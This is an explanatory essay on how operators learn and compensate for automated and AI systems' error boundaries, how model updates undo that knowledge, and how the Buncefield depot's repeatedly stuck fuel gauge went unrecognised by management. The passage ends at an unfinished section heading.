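# How operators learn to compensate for AI weaknesses, and how organisations lose or keep that knowledge

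## What operators know about an automated system's weaknesses

Automated systems at work, from refinery control software to a language model that drafts letters, depend on operators, the people who supervise them and check their results. An operator may be a nurse, a programmer or a control-room supervisor. With use, operators learn where the system goes wrong and adjust for it, often without telling anyone. Their employer sees good results and may credit the system for them. Researchers in engineering psychology, information systems and the sociology of science have all asked what happens to this knowledge when the operators leave or a new version replaces the system.

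*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes a case that Gasser reported in 1986. Some engineering analysts used a program to do calculations on pipes. They trusted it for cold pipes but knew from experience that it gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so for those they entered temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. A newcomer who entered the true figures for a hot pipe would have got a wrong answer.

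### The terms

A compensation is something an operator does to keep a known weakness of a system from affecting the result, as the analysts did. Many compensations break no rule. In another study that Alter cites, staff at a community college counted by hand to verify the figures from their computers. A compensation that departs from the prescribed way of using the system is a workaround, and the false pipe temperatures are a clear example.

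Alter's own definition, which draws on more than 300 articles, is wider. He counts as a workaround any "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" that people make to get past something they see as blocking a goal. This includes hotel managers who get around a limit on email attachments and psychiatrists who fudge diagnosis codes. A 1988 definition, which he considers too narrow, suits operators better: "nonstandard procedures operators devise to compensate for system deficiencies". Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) showed in *Conceptualizing Workarounds* that researchers have not always applied the word to the same phenomena, so a finding about workarounds in one study may not apply to another.

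Workarounds are not always a good idea. Researchers studying hospital barcode systems, which are meant to ensure that the right patient gets the right drug, counted 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including failing batteries and chewed wristbands. Some staff stuck patients' barcodes on doorjambs or computer carts, which let the scan go through without anyone scanning the patient.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and sometimes cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the idea famous. His stock example was the human face. We can pick out one face among thousands but usually cannot say how. In a paper in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, he argued that we rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole, and that we are unsure, or entirely ignorant, of things we know only by relying on them in this way. Staring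 at one feature does not help, because on its own it loses the meaning it had as part of the face. An operator who says that a reading "looks wrong" but cannot explain why may be in the same position.

The sociologist Harry Collins complains that Polanyi tended to mystify tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three kinds according to why it is unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and Collins thinks that people could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a group and knowing what the group will accept, and he can foresee no way of making it explicit. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of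 the baking, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

The three kinds in Collins's account usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to learn, which makes an operator's knowledge harder to preserve. A manager who hears "you just get a feel for it" cannot tell whether the operator is unable to explain further or has never been asked to. Physicists once had a similar problem. A group in Moscow measured how long a small sapphire cylinder kept ringing after they set it vibrating, and for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999, nobody in the West could repeat the result. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes the failure partly to missing tacit knowledge.

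Calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on a system in a given situation and how reliable the system is there. The term comes from research on trust, where *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the match between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. The paper treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator may trust the automation but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, in which people reject a capable machine.

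Lee and See also consider how specific a person's trust in a machine is. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts or distrusts particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust shifts as circumstances change what the machine can do. The pipe analysts' trust had functional specificity. They knew something about the program's error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Experimenters have since tested how people learn where an error boundary lies.

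Institutional knowledge is knowledge that an organisation can still use after the person who gained it has left. A trick that the whole shift knows will survive one resignation even if nobody has written it down. Some organisations routinely write such knowledge down. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for IT service desks, provides for a database of known errors and their workarounds. That seems to be the exception. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, organisations rarely acknowledge workarounds, though one can become official practice if co-workers see it or hear about it and the organisation has a procedure for adopting it.

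### An illustration with 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An experienced operator checks the output and catches 80 of the errors. After she leaves, her successor catches 30.

| Who checks the output | Machine errors | Errors the operator catches | Harmful errors left | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced operator | 100 | 80 | 20 | 98% correct |
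| Successor | 100 | 30 | 70 | 93% correct |
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% correct |

Harmful errors rise from 20 to 70, and the machine has not changed at all.

If *e* is the machine's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the operator catches, the final error rate is *e* × (1 − *c*). For the experienced operator that is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%; for her successor it is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. An organisation that measures only final results knows the final error rate but not *e* or *c*. Over 1,000 cases, 98% accuracy could come from a machine that makes 20 errors with nobody checking, one that makes 40 with an operator who catches half, or one that makes 200 with an operator who catches 90%. Only the machine that makes 20 errors could run unattended without making the results worse. If the experienced operator's manager mistook 98% for the machine's own accuracy and cut the checking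 to save money, harmful errors would rise from 20 to 100, because her machine errs on 10% of cases.

The experienced operator catches 80 errors because she knows where to look. Someone who knows only that the system is right nine times in ten, and so rejects 100 outputs at random, will catch about 10 errors and throw out about 90 good answers. On average, that person's reliance on the system matches its reliability, but this is no help in telling errors from good answers.

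The loss can also be too gradual to notice at first. Suppose ten equally experienced operators share the same work, each handling 100 cases and catching 8 errors in 10. If a newcomer who catches 3 in 10 replaces one of them, harmful errors rise from 20 to 25 and recorded accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%. A count of 20 can vary by four or five between batches by chance, so the effect of the first one or two departures may be undetectable.

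Keeping the machine's original output next to the final decision would help, up to a point. The organisation could then count corrections, 80 under the old operator and 30 under the new one. But a manager could easily read that fall as good news about the machine, unless someone also checked the cases that nobody had corrected. And the count would miss the pipe analysts altogether. They acted before the program ran, so the log would hold a cold pipe and a usable answer, with nothing to correct. (The illustration also assumes that operators never spoil a right answer, which real ones sometimes do.)

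### Five points where the knowledge can stop

The records would have stayed at 98% if the successor had known what her predecessor knew. Such knowledge can fail to pass from an individual to the organisation at five points.

1. The operator cannot put it into words. She spots a doubtful output by its general look and can name no single cue, so a written handover will leave it out. Time spent working side by side may still pass it on: Collins describes how social contact among scientists spreads skills that none of them can set out.

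2. Nobody thinks it worth saying. This is the innocent form of Collins's relational knowledge, which he calls "mismatched saliences". The veteran has forgotten that the thing ever needed learning, and the newcomer does not know enough to ask. A fault that keeps coming back, like the gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot that stuck 14 times, can come to seem part of the job.

3. Somebody says it, but it never enters the organisation's records. Alter quotes a study in which interns handed a list of workarounds to the next generation of interns, an arrangement that lasts as long as each group meets the one after it. Official documents tend to hold something else. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations write down the rule and leave out the cases where it broke. Their example is a policy of showing empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution.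 What the policy omits is the customer who wanted to know the amount of the refund and grew angrier with each expression of sympathy.

4. The operator keeps it back. A workaround may breach a procedure, so that describing it amounts to a confession, and someone whose standing rests on knowing the tricks has little to gain by giving them away. Li and Zhao see a trap here for anyone who tries to fix the problem with better records: a lasting log that ties failures to names can discourage the candour it depends on. Silence also protects the system's reputation, since a private fix can obscure its limits, as Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, found with an AI assistant at a university.

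5. Somebody records it, and the record goes stale or nobody finds it. If the makers of the pipe program had corrected its treatment of hot fluids, the analysts' trick would have begun to produce errors of its own. A note saying "enter hot pipes as cold" is therefore dangerous without the reason for it and the version it applies to.

Recording a workaround is not always the best use of it. Several studies that Alter reviews found that workarounds hide faults that ought to be corrected directly. An organisation that teaches every recruit the workaround also has less reason to repair the program. At one factory, engineers introduced a temporary manual workaround for a new grinding machine, and the operators came to depend on it so heavily that they stopped the engineers from removing it. The factory never got the full use of the machine. Other researchers whom Alter cites argue that no general-purpose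 system fits local work without some tinkering, and that managers should budget for this as a running cost. Both views can be right, because the best use of an operator's knowledge depends on how hard the fault is to repair. If the repair is easy, the knowledge is most useful as a fault report, but if it is slow or impossible, the next operator needs to learn the workaround and when to stop using it.

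Operators can lose calibration, which tells them when to step in, without losing the manual skill to do the job once they have, though the same control room may suffer both losses. A software update can ruin calibration overnight and leave manual skill untouched, whereas skill fades through disuse even if neither the staff nor the machine changes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process may now be inexperienced, and may make the process swing around its target when he takes over. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations to have.

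## Experiments on learning where an AI errs, and on what an update undoes

In real work, it is hard to separate what operators have learned about an AI's error boundary from their skill at the job itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by inventing a task that nobody could be good at. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled boxes on a simulated assembly line as defective or not. The software set the true labels at random, so players could not learn what a defective box looked like. An AI named Marvin proposed a label for every box, and the player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer.

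Accepting Marvin's answer earned $0.04 if it was right and lost $0.16 if it was wrong. Computing earned nothing, so a player who computed gave up four cents whenever Marvin would have been right. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts everything makes 80 × $0.04 and loses 20 × $0.16 per 100 boxes, which comes to zero, the same as computing everything. Players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong. They could do this because his errors followed a rule about visible features such as colour, shape and size. If Marvin is wrong only about blue squares, for example, a player who knows this can compute those, accept the rest and earn $3.20 per 100 boxes.

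The researchers followed one player whose Marvin was wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. This rule was too narrow, and she wrongly trusted Marvin on small blue circles several times before she began to override those too. Later she did so again on a small red circle. It took her about 45 rounds to realise that colour was irrelevant, and she played perfectly from then on. Players can also make the rule too broad and distrust all small shapes. That is cheaper here, because each needless check costs four cents and each misplaced acceptance costs sixteen.

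### Which boundaries people can learn

Players did better when Marvin's errors fitted one description (red squares) than when they fitted either of two (red squares or small circles). They did worse when each box had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of visible features, though, they scored higher when a single description had more conditions, because it picked out a smaller, more specific set of boxes.

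Players found it harder still to learn when Marvin's errors were partly random. In the cleanest version, Marvin was wrong about every box that fitted the rule and right about every other box. In two other versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the boxes that fitted, but still right about all the others. Players learned these boundaries too, with more difficulty. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and about 15% of the others, and the share of players making the best choice hardly rose, staying close to 50%.

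The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is wrong about 15% of ordinary boxes, accepting his answer on one earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 cents, or one cent on average. It earns four cents in the clean version, so players had much less to gain by trusting him here. Still, most operators probably face errors on both sides of the line. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person and a machine often work from different information. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his medicine even though the electronic record does not show it, and the machine may use measurements that the doctor never looks at. Cases that look alike to one then differ to the other, and the machine's errors seem random.

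The game also gave better feedback than most jobs do. Players found out straight away whether each decision had been right, whereas an operator may never learn how a case turned out. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying, so the results describe the better players.

### Replacing the AI halfway through

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran a second set of games for *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, in which they updated Marvin but kept the task the same. Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 they replaced a Marvin that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. For one group the error boundary stayed the same, so the players had nothing to relearn. A second group got a compatible update, which makes no errors where the old version was right. For example, if the old Marvin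 had been wrong about blue squares, the new one might be wrong only about small blue squares. The third group's new Marvin made errors on boxes that the old one had got right.

The compatible update raised scores. The third group did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate Marvin throughout, because they had to learn the boundary again. Their performance eventually stabilised.

In the worst case, an update could cut an experienced player's earnings from $3.20 to $0.20 per 100 boxes. Suppose she knows the old boundary and earns the $3.20 by accepting 80 boxes and computing 20. If she plays as before and all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among the 80 boxes she accepts, she earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16, or $0.20. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn 85 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16, or $1.00. The experienced player earns less because she still computes 20 boxes that Marvin now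 gets right.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of damage with a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

In the example, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. A score of 1 means no new errors. Someone who trusts the machine exactly where the old version was right will earn an average of 4*C* − 16(1 − *C*) cents on each case where she trusts it, which is zero when *C* is 0.80. She will therefore lose money on average if the new version fails on more than one in five of those cases. If a wrong acceptance cost 99 times what a right one earned, the threshold would be one in a hundred.

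The score counts all new errors equally, although some will not harm a particular operator, such as those in a kind of case she always checks anyway. The researchers therefore distinguish an update that suits one user's habits from one that introduces no new errors for anyone. A developer with thousands of users can realistically aim only for the second, and will seldom fully achieve it.

### What ordinary retraining does

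The researchers illustrate the danger with a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate and makes its errors on elderly patients.

To see whether ordinary retraining could produce something like this, they used two common methods, logistic regression and a small neural network, to train classifiers for three tasks. They trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The ROC area in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case (such as a patient who died) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

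| Method | Task | ROC area, old version | ROC area, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
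| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the area under the ROC curve but also introduced errors on many cases that the old version had got right. The worst was logistic regression for predicting hospital deaths, where the new version got about 60% of those cases wrong. The neural network improved more on the same task and introduced far fewer of these errors, so the size of an improvement doesn't predict how many cases the update will break.

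These figures may overstate what happens in practice. A classifier trained on only 200 examples is a weak starting point, and few real updates multiply the data by 25. The compatibility score also depends on where the developer sets the threshold between "will die" and "will survive", but the ROC area does not. A new version can therefore rank patients better and still classify many of them differently because the threshold has moved.

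The proposed remedy is a change to the training itself. Normally a developer trains a classifier to minimise a loss *L*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Nothing in *L* refers to the old version, so a new error costs no more than an old one. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

*L*′ = *L* + λ*D*

*D* is the same loss on examples the old version got right, and zero on the others. If λ is 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts double. Raising λ makes the new version more compatible and, eventually, less accurate. For logistic regression, compatibility at first rose with little drop in accuracy on all three tasks, but further gains reduced accuracy more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's predicted probabilities worked less well, because it also copied the old one's mistakes and misplaced confidence.

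Later researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong after an update a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers, where flips are most likely when a developer adds new categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises other methods, which either limit the rate of negative flips during training or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. An organisation that rents its model cannot use the training methods, and running both models works only while the old one is still available.

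### New versions of language models

With commercial language models, the people who suffer from a negative flip usually have no say in the training. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined three upgrades in OpenAI's sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 900 test questions on graduate-level science, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, 50 times per question. The repetition matters because a language model's answer to the same question can vary, so a single wrong answer after an update may be bad luck. Even allowing for this, every upgrade made the model reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others, in all three kinds of test. Where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 percentage points, the newer model still did worse on up to 8.3% of the questions.

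Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether new errors turn up where the old version was already shaky, as an operator might hope. They used small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from four families. In one example, from an update of Alibaba's Qwen model, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version named the howler monkey. In another example, the task was to write a function that counts collisions when *n* cars drive towards *n* others. The old version correctly gave *n* × *n*, and the new one gave *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs within a single group of *n*.

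On multiple-choice questions, the flips tended to be on questions where the old model had low confidence. On programming problems, the old model's confidence was only weakly linked to the flips, and for some updates it predicted them no better than chance. On one programming test, the new versions failed at least 8% of the problems that the old versions had solved. The programming samples were small, with 10 to 17 flips per update on that test, so the exact rates are uncertain. But an operator who shifts her checking to the old model's weak spots after an update may miss the new errors.

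Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three cases they describe. In the other two, the right answers regained from the old model were largely offset by right answers lost from the new one.

Much office work, unlike a test question, has no single right answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examines which of the things people want from a prompt, the written instruction to a language model, survive an update. The researchers compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found regressions in 22.9% of cases. Large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt had left unstated. After one minor update to GPT-4o, for example, its answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

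This loss is hard for users to guard against. Someone whose model has always produced skimmable answers has no reason to ask for them, and may not realise that her prompt relies on one version's defaults until an update changes them.

An operator also cannot always stay with the version she knows, because every request to a model fails once its provider retires it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He estimates that 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days across the changes he matched. Two coders read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live system and most of the rest as planned changes or tidying up, which implies that about a third of all moves were repairs made after the shutdown. That share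 may be too high, because one of the search terms was also an error message and would tend to turn up late repairs.

In 14 of 180 genuine moves, the failure was invisible because the application caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The work of moving also depended on how closely the developers had fitted their application to the old model. Those who had only written prompts added a median of 6 lines of code, while those who had trained their own variant of the old model added nearly 700, because the variant was useless once the old model was gone.

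### Telling people where the AI fails

Because an update can undo what users have learned about an AI's errors, it would be useful to give them that knowledge in writing. Developers already learn a good deal about a system's weaknesses through testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, proposes that they share this knowledge as "behavior descriptions", short accounts of how the AI performs on particular kinds of case. A new user could then start with some idea of the error boundary instead of having to find it by trial and error.

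Mozannar and colleagues tried a full version of this in 2023. They had software group the cases that an AI got wrong, describe each group in words, and teach the descriptions to users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lessons helped people classifying images with an AI's assistance, but not people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

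Stringham and colleagues suspected that the measure was part of the problem. Mozannar's team had counted how many questions the person and the AI got right together, but someone can know that the model is bad at a question and still not have a better answer. The players in Bansal's game always had a correct alternative, because the compute button was always right. So Stringham's team reused Mozannar's questions and lessons, but asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each question, before and after teaching. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large.

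The result is encouraging but should be treated with some caution. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited after a pilot with crowdworkers went badly. They saw the same 20 questions twice, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. The study also compared participants with themselves before the lesson, so it doesn't show whether a lesson is as good as six months of using the model.

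The lessons also made people worse at predicting the model's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. The researchers found that people had apparently matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. "Do not use it for linear equations in one variable" is easy to follow if you can recognise a linear equation, but a vaguer warning leaves the reader to decide which cases it covers. Much of an experienced operator's skill lies in making that decision.

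The descriptions could be better. Stringham's team tested how well several methods recovered failure patterns the team already knew about, and had a separate model grade the results from 1 to 5. Showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. The method from Mozannar's study never scored above 3.25, so some of the earlier failure may have come from teaching people from inaccurate notes.

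### Whether calibration is worth keeping when systems improve quickly

The payoffs in Bansal's game offer a way to test whether it is worth preserving what people know about the current version's faults if later versions will be better anyway. The table shows what a player would earn per 100 boxes with Marvins of different accuracy.

| Marvin is right | Accepting everything | Knowing the boundary | Value of knowing it |
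|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.00 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| 85% | $1.00 | $3.40 | $2.40 |
| 95% | $3.00 | $3.80 | $0.80 |
| 99% | $3.80 | $3.96 | $0.16 |

The objection is right that knowing the boundary matters less as the AI becomes more accurate. That knowledge is worth the number of errors times the cost of each, so at 99% accuracy it is worth a twentieth of what it was at 80%. When mistakes are minor, such as a clumsy sentence in an internal email, learning the boundary at some point stops being worth the effort. But errors do not become less serious just because they become rarer. If one wrong acceptance costs $16 instead of $0.16, knowing where the 99% accurate Marvin fails is worth $16 per 100 boxes, about four times everything the player can earn from right answers.

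The objection also leaves out the time between versions. In the same worst case, where the new Marvin's errors all fall where the player trusts him, each round she plays by her old habits costs her an average of 3 cents compared with no update. Once she has learned the new boundary, she earns $3.40 per 100 boxes instead of $3.20, a gain of 0.2 cents a round. She therefore needs 15 good rounds to make up for each bad one, or 150 to make up for ten. If another such update arrives before then, she starts again while still behind. Compatible updates would avoid this, but Xu and Wu's results suggest that updates to language models are not compatible by default. According to trackers that Kim cites, the lifetime of a commercial model has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12, which leaves less time to recover the loss.

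Better systems may also be harder to learn. If a player needs to see nine errors to work out the rule, she will need about 45 rounds with a Marvin that is right 80% of the time, and about 900 with one that is right 99% of the time. A better system's errors may also have less of a pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one tests and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are old now and the threshold is arbitrary, but if the trend holds, a short list of known weaknesses will cover a shrinking share of errors.

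The objection is strongest against keeping old knowledge unchanged. The experienced player who did not adjust earned $0.20, while the newcomer with no prior knowledge earned $1.00, and instructions written around an old model's faults can become outdated in the same way. An organisation would do better to keep the cases its people learned from, with the correct answers, because it can test any new version on them and see what has changed.

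The software company Tursio did roughly this with its prompts, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). When a new model arrives, its engineers run a set of test tasks, use a guide to earlier fixes to rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and repeat until everything passes. If a failure then shows up in the current workload, they add it to the tests. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cuts the work to a couple of weeks. But the company is describing its own method, and some of the saving may just come from the engineers' practice.

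Few of the projects in Kim's data seem to work this way. Only 4.5% of the messages describing a change of model mention an evaluation or regression test, though 11% of the changes add at least a line of checking code. Experience did not make developers more likely to move before a shutdown. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of the moves came after the shutdown, both the first time and on later occasions, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

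## Buncefield: a fuel gauge that stuck 14 times

Staff at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, also dealt with the same fault repeatedly, and their employer learned little from it. The gauge on one of the petrol tanks kept sticking, and the staff knew how to free it. On the night of 10 December 2005 it stuck while the tank was filling, and nobody noticed. The tank overflowed, and just after six the next morning the petrol vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday, when the industrial estate next door was quiet. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion and calls it Britain's most costly industrial accident.

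Criminal proceedings kept some of the causes out of the official reports for five years. The fullest account came in 2011 with the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards, and the authority combines the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, with the Environment Agency.)

### The gauge and the people who watched it

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. It belonged to a joint venture of the oil companies Total and Chevron, and Total ran the site. A gauge measured the fuel level and sent the reading to the control room, where eight supervisors worked 12-hour shifts. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield* explains that they supervised the movement of fuel and not necessarily other staff, so they were operators in the ordinary sense. Their one screen for all the tanks could show only one tank in full at a time.

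The tank returned to service on 31 August 2005 after maintenance. Between then and 11 December its gauge stuck 14 times, about once a week. When it stuck, the reading stayed the same even if the fuel level changed. Sometimes a supervisor freed the gauge by "stowing" it, which meant raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times the supervisors called in Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges. Nobody properly established why the gauge kept sticking.

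Stowing could compensate for a stuck gauge only if somebody noticed that it had stuck. To see that a reading had stopped changing, a supervisor had to bring up that tank's window on the screen and remember the earlier reading.

### The last night

*Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (Steel, 2009), the later court judgment on who should pay for the damage, gives the most detailed timeline of the night. The table combines it with the regulator's timeline. The time when the fuel reached the independent switch is an estimate based on how fast the level was rising.

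| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline whose flow rate another site controls. |
| 19:00 | The night shift takes over. |
| About 03:05 | The gauge sticks at 12.188 metres. |
| 03:29 | The fuel passes the "high" alarm level, 12.630 metres. No alarm sounds. |
| 03:34 | The fuel passes the "high-high" alarm level, 12.730 metres. No alarm sounds. |
| About 03:55 | The fuel reaches the independent switch, at 13.114 metres. The switch does nothing. |
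| 05:20 to 05:37 | Petrol begins to spill from vents in the roof (Steel gives the earlier time, the regulator the later). |
| 05:38 | Security cameras record a white mist near the tank. |
| 05:50 | A tanker driver reports a strong smell of petrol. |
| 05:53 | The pipeline's controllers raise the flow from about 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without telling the depot. |
| 05:59 | A supervisor radios that a tank seems to have split. His colleague diverts the wrong pipeline, so the overflow continues. |
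| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignites the vapour. |

The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them relied on the same gauge. When the gauge stuck at 12.188 metres, its reading was below all three thresholds, so none of the alarms went off. A later version of the software could raise an alarm if a tank's reading stayed the same while it was filling, but the depot had not upgraded.

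Supervisors relied on these alarms to know when to change tanks. Steel found that more than one filling in five had set off a high-level alarm. Guidance from the American Petroleum Institute, which both sides in the case accepted as best practice, warns against using such alarms to control routine filling. The supervisors judged the gauge's reliability better than that of the alarms. They knew that the gauge stuck, but kept waiting for alarms that depended on its reading and so could not sound when it stuck.

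They could also have worked out when the tank would be full. The delivery was 8,400 cubic metres, and the tank had room for 4,971 below the "high" alarm level, so somebody would have to switch tanks during the night. At the planned rate of about 500 cubic metres an hour, the petrol would reach that level at roughly 04:45. It came in somewhat faster, but a supervisor who had acted on the estimate would still have changed tanks half an hour before the overflow.

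### The padlock

The independent switch was a backup for the gauge, but it failed because a padlock was missing. If the fuel rose too high, the tank's floating lid was supposed to lift a weight, and the switch would then close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound an alarm.

The switch had a test lever, which was horizontal in normal use. A technician tested the switch by removing the padlock and raising the lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as rising fuel would. He was then supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and put the padlock back. Without the padlock, the lever could drop into a lower position, which was useful only on tanks where the switch guarded against a low level. On Tank 912, this position disabled the switch. A switch could therefore pass its test and be disabled as soon as the technician let go of the lever.

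TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, had designed the switch to need the padlock but did not make clear to customers how important the padlock was. Motherwell's staff, who installed the switch in July 2004, seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Nobody at the depot knew it had to go back on after a test. According to Steel, the November 2005 service, the last before the accident, left the switch without its padlock.

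The users knew about the gauge's weakness, but their managers did not know how bad it was. TAV, the supplier, knew something about the padlock that the users needed to know. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, since TAV could have explained the danger in a sentence or two. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so technicians can now avoid the danger without knowing about it.

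In the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025), an anniversary issue, the former HSE inspector Wayne Vernon recalls examining a switch on a surviving tank that the same company operated. The switch had no padlock, although another company's tanks, on the other side of a chain-link fence, all had them. Vernon takes this as evidence that the neighbours had a better safety culture. He may be right, but they need not have understood the switch any better, since a company that locked everything out of habit would have been just as safe.

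### How the fault stayed in the control room

Once a supervisor had stowed the gauge and the reading began to move, he had no fault left to show anyone. The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially for faults that they or Motherwell had quickly fixed. They recorded some of the stickings as faults, but the defect log did not show that there had been 14. Hospital nurses also often fail to report problems they fix themselves.

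The next chance to pass on the information was the handover between shifts. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for it but knew they were not paid for the time. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines, the Finaline, which the supervisors controlled themselves. It also recorded the situation at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it, so a gauge that had stuck at midnight but was working at seven would not appear.

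The weak handover also did direct harm on the last night. Steel, the judge, pieced together what probably happened. The day supervisor started his shift believing, from what his colleague had told him, that the Finaline was filling Tank 912. He found that it was filling Tank 915, and later directed a delivery from another pipeline into 912. He did not mention this when the same colleague returned that evening, apparently because he thought it was enough that unleaded petrol was going into unleaded tanks. That colleague diverted the Finaline at 05:59, while the other pipeline kept filling 912. Steel was cautious about this account because no supervisor gave evidence and two log entries from the night named the right pipeline.

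Each of the eight supervisors also used the alarm levels differently. Some fillings went past the "high" alarm and, when storage was short, a few went past "high-high". The written procedures gave no guidance on whether this was acceptable. A supervisor who found a tank fuller than expected could not easily tell whether something had gone wrong or a colleague had filled it that far on purpose.

No single supervisor saw the whole problem. If two of the eight supervisors were on duty each time the gauge stuck, and the 14 occasions fell evenly among them, each would have been there for three or four in over three months, which is easy to dismiss as a nuisance. Motherwell's staff did not ask why the depot kept calling them, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff on site did not realise how unreliable the equipment was.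 A careful interview with a departing supervisor would have recovered the trick of stowing, but to learn that the gauge was failing about once a week, someone would have had to add up what all eight had seen.

### Warnings that did reach management

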